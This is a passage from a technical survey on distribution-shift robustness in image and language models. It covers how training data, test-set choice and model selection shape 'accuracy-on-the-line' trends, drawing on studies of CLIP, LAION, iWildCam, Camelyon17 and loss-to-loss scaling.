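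The resulting classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Their effective robustness was similar, so a model can rise above the ImageNet line without learning from language. The contrastive objective was not sufficient to produce this effect, since models trained with SimCLR and two similar methods on ImageNet images had little or no effective robustness.

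The team tried more than a hundred variations of the captions used at test time, some with random words around the class name. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and the gain was the same as mixing in random guesses would give.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. They did not run a new experiment on the number of images, but relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a training set fall on the same line. They credit the distribution's greater diversity, but they did not establish which property matters, because they compared whole collections and did not vary diversity by itself. The source website probably does not explain the difference, because the captioned ImageNet images and the YFCC images all came from Flickr. The two collections differ in how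 people selected the pictures.

### Six sources and their mixtures

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, extended the comparison to six collections of captioned images. They trained every model with the CLIP method and a ResNet-50 image network, and varied the training set size and the length of training to get a range of accuracies from each source. The collections had 5 to 15 million images each and came from Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT) and the stock-photo site Shutterstock.

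Models from all six pretraining sources fell on the same line on ImageNet-V2. On the other shifts the lines separated, and their order changed from one test set to the next. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. The effect of the training data on a line's position therefore depends on the shifted test set, so the six sources can't be ranked by a single level of robustness.

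Nguyen and colleagues replaced half of a set of 15 million YFCC images with LAION images. The CLIP models trained on this mixture formed a line between the YFCC line and the LAION line, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Doubling the data by using all 30 million images from both sources gave nearly the same line. When the team varied the proportions within the 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one position to the other. They found the same pattern for ordinary ResNet classifiers trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, so it isn't specific to CLIP.

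Averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources also predicted the line of a mixture, without training on the mixture itself. Combining a model trained on YFCC with one trained on LAION, with equal weights, produced classifiers that fell on the line of models trained on an equal mixture of the two. The same method predicted the line for a mixture of three sources.

### Why the training data could set the slope

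Nguyen and colleagues also proved a result that shows how such a family of lines can arise. As in the theorem of Miller and colleagues, there are two classes and the classifiers are linear, but now the training data have a direction of their own. In the training data, the two classes differ along a direction $t$. In the ID test set they differ along $u_1$, and in the OOD test set along $u_2$. Each test set $k$ also has a signal-to-noise ratio $s_k$, which is higher when the classes are easier to separate. A classifier with weights $w$ then has the probit accuracy

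$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_k) = s_k\cos(w,u_k),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Training on a finite sample recovers $t$ with some random error. In a space of many dimensions, this error is nearly perpendicular to both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so it shrinks the two cosines by the same factor $q$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_k) \approx q\,s_k\cos(t,u_k).$$

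A larger sample or a less noisy algorithm brings $q$ closer to 1. Dividing the expression for the OOD set by the one for the ID set removes $q$ and leaves a line through the origin with the slope

$$a = \frac{s_2\cos(t,u_2)}{s_1\cos(t,u_1)}.$$

The sample size and the algorithm move a model along the line, and the training distribution decides which line it is.

For example, suppose the two test sets are equally noisy, so that $s_1=s_2$. Training collection A has a cosine of 0.8 with the ID set and 0.4 with the OOD set, which gives a slope of 0.5. For collection B both cosines are 0.6, so the slope is 1. A model with 90% ID accuracy then has about 74% OOD accuracy if it was trained on A and 90% if it was trained on B. But the B model needs a larger $q$, and so more data or better training, to reach 90% ID accuracy, because its training data resemble the ID set less.

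The formula also accounts for the mixtures. Training on equal parts of A and B, with equally strong signals, averages the two directions. The averages for the ID and OOD sets are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.5, so the slope is about 0.71, and a model with 90% ID accuracy has about 82% OOD accuracy. Under this formula, a mixture of two sources can never have a steeper line than the source with the steeper line has alone.

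If the two test sets differ only in how noisy they are, $u_1$ and $u_2$ point in the same direction, so the cosines cancel, the slope becomes $s_2/s_1$, and every training source gives the same line. This may be why the six lines coincided on ImageNet-V2, which was designed to replicate ImageNet, and separated on sketches and on objects in odd poses.

However, the proof assumes that every training method recovers the same direction $t$ on average and methods differ only in random error. A method that consistently preferred some features would recover a different direction and have a different slope, even with the same training data. So the theorem shows that training data can produce separate lines, but it assumes that the choice of method doesn't.

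### How little pretraining is enough?

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed one property of the pretraining data at a time, fine-tuned the resulting networks on the 129,809 training pictures of the wildlife dataset iWildCam, and checked whether the line moved. They used several network designs and stopped fine-tuning at different points to get a range of scores. Their lines relate macro F1 scores rather than accuracies. Macro F1 is an average over species that gives rare animals the same weight as common ones.

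| Change to the pretraining data | Line after fine-tuning on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images from ImageNet or iNaturalist | Clearly above the line for training from scratch |
| 5,000 images from either source | About the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| The same classes merged into 5 | Lower, but still well above training from scratch |
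| Only animals, or only objects | About the same as each other |
| Four times the classes, with a quarter of the images in each | No change |
| A third of the subclasses in each broad class | No change |
| Computer-generated fractals | Between training from scratch and natural images |

iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi that naturalists have identified. It seems a better preparation for recognising wildlife than ImageNet, but the two gave much the same line. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects also worked as well as pretraining on its animals, although the later task consists entirely of animals. Only about 1% of a checked sample of ImageNet images had both an animal and an object label, so hidden animals in the object pictures are unlikely to explain the result. Images from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, matched natural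 photographs when the team used 150,000 of them and fell slightly behind at 1.2 million.

The number of pretraining images had the most influence in these experiments, whereas Fang and colleagues had ruled it out as a cause of CLIP's robustness and credited the images' distribution. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million images from LAION and tested them zero-shot on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The tenfold increase in data did not noticeably change the line, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that much larger differences in size might have an effect.

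The two findings are compatible if adding images has a different effect in each experiment. A zero-shot CLIP model learns from one source, and a larger sample from that source has the same distribution. A fine-tuned wildlife model learns first from the pretraining images and then from the wildlife pictures, so adding pretraining images changes the balance between the two sources, as changing the proportions did in the mixtures of YFCC and LAION. With 5,000 pretraining images, the 129,809 wildlife pictures would dominate what the network learns. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and it fits the fractals badly, since it is hard to see what a network could learn from them about unfamiliar cameras. Pretraining may also help simply by giving the network a better starting point.

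The effect also levelled off. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned several CLIP models on iWildCam, some pretrained on 15 million images from YFCC or LAION and others on OpenAI's 400 million. All of them fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Nguyen and colleagues had measured differences between pretraining sources in zero-shot use, but these differences did not appear after fine-tuning on iWildCam.

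DomainNet contains the same classes of object in several styles, such as sketches and infographics. Ramanujan and colleagues trained models on each style, with and without ImageNet pretraining, and tested them on every other style. For most pairs of styles, the pretrained models and the others also did not fall on separate lines. The clearest exception was the shift from infographics to sketches, where pretraining on 5,000 images again gave no benefit. Merging the ImageNet classes into 232 groups removed nearly all of the gain from pretraining on this shift but not on iWildCam, so the properties of pretraining data that matter can differ from one shift to another.

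### The same question for language models

Language models offer a larger test, because researchers can train very different designs on the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) applied the idea from the image studies to over 6,000 checkpoints, comparing losses instead of accuracies. A language model's loss on a text is low when the model gives high probability to each successive piece of that text. For tasks with questions, they measured the loss on the correct answer, given the question.

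Across their models, the loss $L_y$ on one dataset was related to the loss $L_x$ on another by a shifted power law,

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y.$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model with the given pretraining data could reach on the two datasets, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. Subtracting these minimum losses and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope $\kappa$, which serves the same purpose as the trend line on probit axes. The curve fit less well for models early in training, when losses are high.

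To find out what moves the curve, the team changed one factor at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. The main factors were the pretraining data, the architecture and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. They could not train every combination, so they compared models that differed in one of these factors and matched in the other two, adding published models where they had none of their own. The architectures included Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model that processes text by updating a running internal state.

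Changing the pretraining data shifted the curves substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection, The Pile, moved the curve slightly. Replacing Llama with Mamba made very little difference, as did most changes of tokenizer. Model size, context length and optimisation settings had almost no effect. The table gives the losses of six models of about 420 million parameters, each after roughly eight billion tokens of training. The validation losses are averages over five collections of general text, and the test losses are averages over five question sets, including MMLU (exam questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

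| Pretraining data | Architecture | Validation loss | Test loss | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| The Pile UC | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 4.14 |
| The Pile UC | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.18 |

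The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have nearly equal validation losses, but their test losses differ by 0.7 to 0.9. Mamba and Llama models trained on the same data differ by at most 0.16. But most of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from MMLU, and the C4 models do better on PIQA. Which pretraining data look best depends on the test, as it did with the six image collections.

The makers of the FineWeb datasets published "ablation models", trained to compare choices of data, that did not fit the pattern. These models were notably off the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models, even when matched on pretraining data and architecture. Their tokenizer was different, but other changes of tokenizer had mattered little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point to weight tying, which means using the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, as a possible explanation. The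 ablation models used it and their own models did not, but they did not test whether it caused the difference. They also cite work in which gradually deepening a network during training changed how loss translated into accuracy. Pretraining data had the largest influence among the factors they tried, but a design choice they did not try may also shift the curve.

A regular relationship between losses also doesn't guarantee one between accuracies. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, yet their loss on the correct answers followed the power law closely. This can happen because a model can give the right answer more probability without ranking it first. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly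 and predictably with pretraining loss on only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, got worse or had no clear trend.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse which pretraining dataset looks better. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering benchmark, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4 when the horizontal axis was loss on C4 text, but worse when it was loss on computer code. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had reported that their results did not depend on this choice. They may still be right that different pretraining data produce separate curves, but the order of those curves is less certain. Shi and colleagues found the same problem with the choice of ID test set for image models.

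By late 2026 some researchers were using the regularity as a working assumption. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compare network designs by pretraining loss, using models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They assume that models with equal loss will have equal capabilities if the pretraining data stay the same. They limit the method to research that changes the model but not the data, and expect research on the data to need different techniques.

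### Three datasets instead of two

Models do not all fall on a single line for ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and iWildCam, as they would if the dataset reading were right. The difficulty-and-skill model also fails on these datasets, because a sketch can be hard for a network trained only on photographs and easy for one trained on many drawings, even if the two are equally accurate on ImageNet. The difficulty-and-skill model does better on ImageNet-V2, where networks trained on each of Nguyen and colleagues' six image collections fell on the same line.

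Most of the controlled comparisons still support a weaker version of the claim that the line comes from the datasets. In this version, the line depends on the training data as well as the two test sets, so each training distribution has its own line. But accepting it means giving up part of the original claim, because the training data are a property of the models. Researchers who plot only models trained on ImageNet have already chosen which line they will see, and those who mix models trained on different sources may fit a line that doesn't describe the models from any single source.

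An engineer can therefore safely choose a model by ID score only when the candidates are on the same line. Of the two versions of CLIP, the one with the fitted classifier had higher ImageNet accuracy but was slightly worse on average under shift.

Even three datasets do not always determine the line. Weight decay shifted it on iWildCam, the ablation models fell off the line for unknown reasons, and the models trained from scratch on iWildCam were widely scattered despite having the same training images. Like the earlier image studies, the comparisons that found little effect of architecture or method did not include methods designed to make models with the same training data rely on different features.

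## Do the separate lines depend on which test set is called in-distribution?

The plots that show CLIP above the ImageNet models have ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis. ImageNet is in-distribution for models trained on it, but it is a shifted test set for a zero-shot CLIP model, whose in-distribution images are captioned ones like those it was trained on. In 2023, Shi and colleagues redrew the plots with accuracy on such captioned images on the horizontal axis.

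They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. When the horizontal axis is ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC line is above the ImageNet line except at very low accuracies. Fang and colleagues had taken this pattern as a sign that the YFCC models are more robust. When the horizontal axis is accuracy on held-out YFCC images instead, the ImageNet line is mostly above the YFCC line. The models and their ImageNet-V2 scores are the same in both plots, but the group that looks more robust is whichever one was not trained on the dataset used for the horizontal axis.

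YFCC and LAION, the web collection that Shi and colleagues also studied, have captions but no class labels. Shi and colleagues therefore generated labels by searching each image's text for ImageNet class names, using the tags for YFCC and the whole caption for LAION. They accepted a label only if the text matched exactly one class. From each class with at least 100 labelled images, they set aside 50 for testing and excluded them from the training data. The YFCC test set has 22,550 images in 451 classes, and the LAION test set has 20,400 images in 408 classes.

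Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labelling could give better test sets. Errors in the automatic labels might also favour the CLIP models over ImageNet classifiers, because CLIP models learn from the captions people give their pictures, including misleading ones, and ImageNet classifiers do not.

### Two lines on one plane

If each group looks better on the other group's axis, a plot needs both axes. Shi and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against the two ID accuracies in three dimensions and found that the models lay close to a plane on the logit scale:

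$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) + b.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracies on the two ID test sets, and least squares gives the two weights and the constant. A model's effective robustness is now its OOD accuracy minus the accuracy the plane predicts.

An invented example shows how a plane can produce two contradictory plots. Let $x$ and $y$ be a model's logit accuracies on the first and second ID test sets, and suppose that every model obeys

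$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = 0.6x + 0.4y - 0.5.$$

Group A trained on the first source and does better on that source's test set, so $y = x - 1$. Group B trained on the second source, so $y = x + 1$. Substituting for $y$ gives the lines with $x$ on the horizontal axis, and substituting for $x$ gives the lines with $y$ on the horizontal axis.

| Horizontal axis | Line for group A | Line for group B | Higher line |
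|---|---|---|---|
| First test set | $x - 0.9$ | $x - 0.1$ | B, by 0.8 |
| Second test set | $y + 0.1$ | $y - 1.1$ | A, by 1.2 |

When both models have 73% accuracy (a logit of 1) on the first test set, the A model has 52% OOD accuracy and the B model has 71%. When both have 73% on the second test set, the A model has 75% OOD accuracy and the B model has 48%. The groups differ by 2 in $y - x$, and the gap between their lines is this difference times the weight of the test set left out of the plot, which is 0.4 when the first test set is plotted and 0.6 when the second is. The order of the lines therefore reverses between the two plots whenever both weights are positive.

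If one weight is close to zero, the gap disappears in one of the plots instead of reversing. This seems to happen on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions. The YFCC models look more robust there than the ImageNet models when ImageNet accuracy is on the horizontal axis, but about equally robust when YFCC accuracy is.

Language models also tend to have lower loss on text from the dataset they were trained on. In their study of loss curves, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two Llama models with 365 million parameters, one on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4. The FineWeb-Edu model's loss is 0.40 lower than the C4 model's on FineWeb-Edu text but 0.47 higher on C4 text. Changing the horizontal axis from FineWeb-Edu loss to C4 loss therefore shifts the two models by 0.87 relative to each other, more than the 0.56 gap between their average losses on the question sets.

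### How well does the plane fit?

Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two ID accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained some models on random subsets of each source, from 5% to 50% of the data, to get a range of accuracies. They trained others on mixtures of two sources in various proportions, which gave accuracies between those of models trained on either source alone. The ImageNet and LAION comparison uses 37 ImageNet models, 14 LAION models and 56 models trained on mixtures. The table compares the plane with a single line fitted to all 107 models using only ImageNet accuracy.

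| Shifted test set | R², line | R², plane | LAION models' effective robustness, line | LAION models' effective robustness, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

Averaged over the four test sets, the LAION models' effective robustness falls from 5.96 points to about 0, while the ImageNet models' rises from −5.05 points to about 0. The ImageNet models start below zero because the baseline here runs between the two groups, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to standard ImageNet models only. The LAION models' final average combines a remaining advantage on ObjectNet with a deficit on sketches.

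The change is smaller for YFCC, from 2.59 points to 0.77, because a single line already had an R² of at least 0.88 on every test set. The plane also accounts for most of an earlier finding that ImageNet models used zero-shot on CIFAR-10 fall on their own line. Including ImageNet accuracy reduces their average effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.91 points to 0.56.

Some of this improvement is automatic. Adding a second predictor can never lower the R² of a least-squares fit, and any two parallel lines in three dimensions lie on a common plane. The pure groups alone would therefore be weak evidence for a shared plane. The models trained on mixtures provide a better test. When Shi and colleagues fit the plane without these models, it still predicted the models' OOD accuracy with an average error of 0.5 to 2.9 points in the LAION comparison.

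They also tested models not used in the fit. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, and SLIP combines CLIP's training with SimCLR. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning. The table gives effective robustness in points.

| Models | Pretraining data | Average, line | Average, plane | ImageNet-R, plane | ImageNet-Sketch, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | 3.12 | 2.49 |
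| OpenCLIP | LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | 7.49 | −1.31 |
| SLIP | YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | 5.75 | 2.11 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 2.27 | 7.50 |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | 3.30 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 4.41 |
| WiSE-FT | LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 7.40 | 10.21 |

The plane removes most of OpenCLIP's apparent advantage, but the LAION version is still 7.49 points above the plane's prediction on ImageNet-R. That model was trained on about 400 million LAION images, while the LAION models used to fit the plane had at most 15 million, so the prediction is an extrapolation to much higher accuracies. The gap could arise because the relationship curves at high accuracy or because the model is more robust.

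WiSE-FT is a clearer exception, at 10.21 points on sketches for the LAION version. For LAION models with ordinary fine-tuning, the plane's predictions of accuracy on sketches were off by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the line.

Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about SLIP and WiSE-FT. SLIP trains on altered images, which may change its training distribution, and it is unclear what the training distribution is for an averaged model like WiSE-FT. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the claim that only the data matter hard to refute, because one can always say that the two axes don't cover the training distribution of a model that falls far from the plane.

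### What does a score of zero mean?

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once both ID accuracies are taken into account. The good fit shows that two accuracies predict a third, but not whether broad training data make a model more robust, because the second ID accuracy can already reflect any benefit from those data.

The invented example can illustrate this too. Suppose that each source gives its models some amount $s$ of skill with unusual images, with $s=-1$ for group A and $s=+1$ for group B. This skill raises logit accuracy on the second test set by $s$ and OOD accuracy by $0.4s$, so that $y = x + s$ and

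$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = x + 0.4s - 0.5 = 0.6x + 0.4y - 0.5.$$

This is the same plane as before. Both groups have zero effective robustness, although the second source gave its models a skill that helps under the shift. We cannot use the numbers to distinguish this case from one in which neither source has any special benefit.

LAION contains drawings and paintings as well as photographs, so accuracy on held-out LAION images partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. Comparing models with the same LAION accuracy therefore controls for some of the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test.

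The linear model of Nguyen and colleagues, in which probit accuracy on test set $k$ is $s_k\cos(w,u_k)$, suggests another reason for the good fit. If every model learns from two sources with directions $t_1$ and $t_2$, or from a mixture of them, its weights, scaled to length 1, are $\alpha t_1+\beta t_2$ plus random error that hardly affects the test scores. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_k) \approx s_k\left[\alpha\cos(t_1,u_k) + \beta\cos(t_2,u_k)\right].$$

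With three test sets, each model's three accuracies depend linearly on only two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the points lie on a plane whatever the third test set contains. Models trained on a third source would add another number and would generally fall off the plane. In this simplified setting, the plane comes from sampling models with two training sources, just as a single line comes from sampling models with one.

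Shi and colleagues compared only two sources at a time. They note that the method extends to more sources, with one in-distribution test set for each, but that this would require training more models. The method also requires knowing every model's training data, so it cannot be applied directly to models whose training data is private.

The plane also does not replace the line when all models share a source. Among the 14 LAION models, the two methods gave partly opposite rankings on ImageNet-V2, with a rank correlation of −0.49 on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Shi and colleagues recommend using both methods.

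### Are the shifted test sets new to web-trained models?

The vertical axis has a similar problem. Researchers chose sketches and paintings as shifted test sets because ImageNet is almost entirely photographs. A model trained on web data may have seen many sketches, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first counted near-duplicates between test and training images. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of the sketches least like anything in LAION.

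To test whether such images explain CLIP's robustness, the team retrained it without them. They started with 200 million LAION images and added the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that ImageNet image was. They measured similarity with another CLIP model. The remaining data were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

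This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet, where the line for ImageNet models predicts only about 14% on the sketches, so even without the close matches it was about 30 points above the line. But deleting every close match to the test sketches of dogs could still leave a sketch of a cat in the training data. The team noted this and did not claim to have measured performance on an entirely new style.

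A year later the same group removed the style itself (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the other images. At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The share was still at least 6.4% in the data from the 2023 experiment, from which images close to any of six test sets had been removed.

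The team then trained CLIP models on 57 million images that the classifier had confidently identified as natural, and on other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned test sets.

| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
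| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as models trained on random LAION images. The ratio was stable for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. The strict sorting also discarded many ambiguous images, so the natural set may be narrower than LAION in other ways. But adding renditions back was enough to restore the lost accuracy, which suggests that their absence caused the drop.

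Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness on sketches and renditions comes from training on such images, which challenges their 2023 interpretation. But training on such images does not explain every separate line. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION.

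The result also suggests a test of the plane that Shi and colleagues fitted. A model trained only on LAION's natural images should do well on most of the LAION test set but poorly on ImageNet-R, so it would probably fall below the plane. If it did, the two axes would be proxies for exposure to renditions.

Some of the benefit of broad data does carry over to new styles, so how new a style is to a model is a matter of degree. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs combined with chosen styles from DomainNet, keeping the total number of images similar. A model trained almost only on photographs reached 19.5% on sketches. With clip art, paintings and other styles but no added sketches, it reached 30.1%, and with sketches of the tested classes it reached 44.3%. The other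 styles provided a little over two-fifths of the gain. They did not help with Quickdraw, a set of very simple drawings, and some styles helped much more than others.

The objects in a test set matter as well as the style of its images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises linearly only as the concept's frequency in the pretraining data grows exponentially. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. The model did worse on more distant datasets (correlation −0.76). However, a distance score based only on the images barely correlated with performance (−0.10), while one based on the class names had a correlation of −0.61. The decline seems to have more to do with unfamiliar classes than with unfamiliar-looking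 images.

Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget the DomainNet styles by further training. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a control model, but on ImageNet-Sketch the difference was much smaller, at 30.7% compared with 31.5%. CLIP could evidently still recognize objects in sketches in general, so further training is a poor substitute for training a model without sketches.

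Another option is to build test images that are rare even on the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that are themselves pictures. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C, an older set with blur, noise and similar distortions, is about 40. The accuracies of nine models pretrained on the two-billion-image version of LAION had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common shifted test sets. Part of the spread on LAION-C arises because Li and colleagues made the distortions range from almost harmless to nearly impossible. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on these images, so web-trained models can cope with at least some distortions that are rare in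 their training data.

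## Did earlier studies miss falling trends because of the models they chose?

The trend lines so far differ in slope and height, but nearly all rise. The example of cows on grass and camels on sand shows that a falling trend is possible in principle, so researchers have had to explain why they hardly ever saw one. Shifts that produce falling trends may be rare in real data, or the models in the plots may have been too similar or too carefully selected for such a trend to show. Much of the argument concerns Camelyon17-WILDS, a medical dataset on which even the main study of accuracy-on-the-line found no clear line.

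### Tumour images from a new hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS contains small patches of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The task is to classify whether a patch contains any tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The OOD test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training set and stains and images its samples differently.

In 2021 Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks and random-feature models on these patches from scratch. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%. The R² was 0.40, and it barely changed when they averaged each model's accuracies over ten training runs, so random variation between runs does not explain the scatter. The team then changed how they trained the models or when they stopped training.

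| Models | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped at the best score on ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped at the best score on separate OOD validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Trained on images with randomly altered colours | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The test sets are the same in every row, but R² ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. Training with altered colours, which imitate the differences in staining between hospitals, raised average OOD accuracy considerably. But all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so Miller and colleagues could not tell whether weaker models would follow the same trend.

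The images may also cause some of the scatter. The dataset comes from 50 slides, ten of them in the OOD test set, and patches from the same slide look alike. To imitate this, the team built test sets of airplanes and cats from a few original photographs and many altered copies of each. The linear fit was very poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds. Repetition in the training images had far less effect.

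### Thirty-one thousand networks and no falling trend

A year later, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, compared many more pairs of datasets, with 172 ID and OOD pairs drawn from ten tasks. They took networks of nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on one dataset and tested them on others with the same classes. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks. The scatter plots fell into four patterns.

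| Pattern | Example of a shift | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art to sketches (DomainNet) | OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy |
| Vertical line | Sketches to photographs (PACS) | Similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy |
| Horizontal line | Infographics to very simple drawings (DomainNet) | OOD accuracy is close to zero for every model |
| No clear trend | One wildlife camera to another (Terra Incognita) | OOD accuracy is almost unrelated to ID accuracy |

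The pattern depended mostly on the task. Nearly all the pairs from DomainNet gave a rising line, and almost all those from SVIRO, a set of computer-generated car interiors, gave a vertical one. The architectures and training settings were the same throughout, so these differences must come from the data. To that extent the study supports the view that the datasets determine the trend, but it contradicts the idea that the trend is usually a line.

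The team saw no falling trend in any of the 172 plots and wrote that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". They advised practitioners to focus on ID accuracy even where the points do not form a line. They said trade-offs may exist but thought they were uncommon unless someone chooses the test set adversarially.

However, the plots covered a limited range of models. They left out networks fine-tuned on only a few examples and networks in which only the last layer was fine-tuned. The remaining networks came from nine architectures, three kinds of data augmentation and four combinations of learning rate and training length, which gives up to 108 networks per plot. The team chose the four combinations to include the best settings for each architecture. Each point is a fully trained network, not a checkpoint saved partway through training.

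On Camelyon17 these networks formed a vertical line. Each of the nine architectures averaged between 96% and 98% on the ID test and between 79% and 86% on the OOD test. Architectures with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher OOD accuracy (rank correlation of about 0.8), but the differences were small compared with their standard errors.

### Retraining the last layer

Earlier studies found no falling trends. This did not match the experience of Teney and colleagues, who set out to find a falling trend on Camelyon17. They varied the random seed, the length of training and the features the models used, rather than comparing architectures.

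They started with ten networks of the same architecture, DenseNet-121, that the makers of the dataset had already trained from different seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into a prediction. They then retrained this layer from scratch with ten new seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 models (10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 training lengths), all trained by ordinary ERM.

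For a second group of models, they trained 24 linear classifiers side by side in every run and penalised them for relying on the same features. The full loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h), \qquad h = f(x).$$

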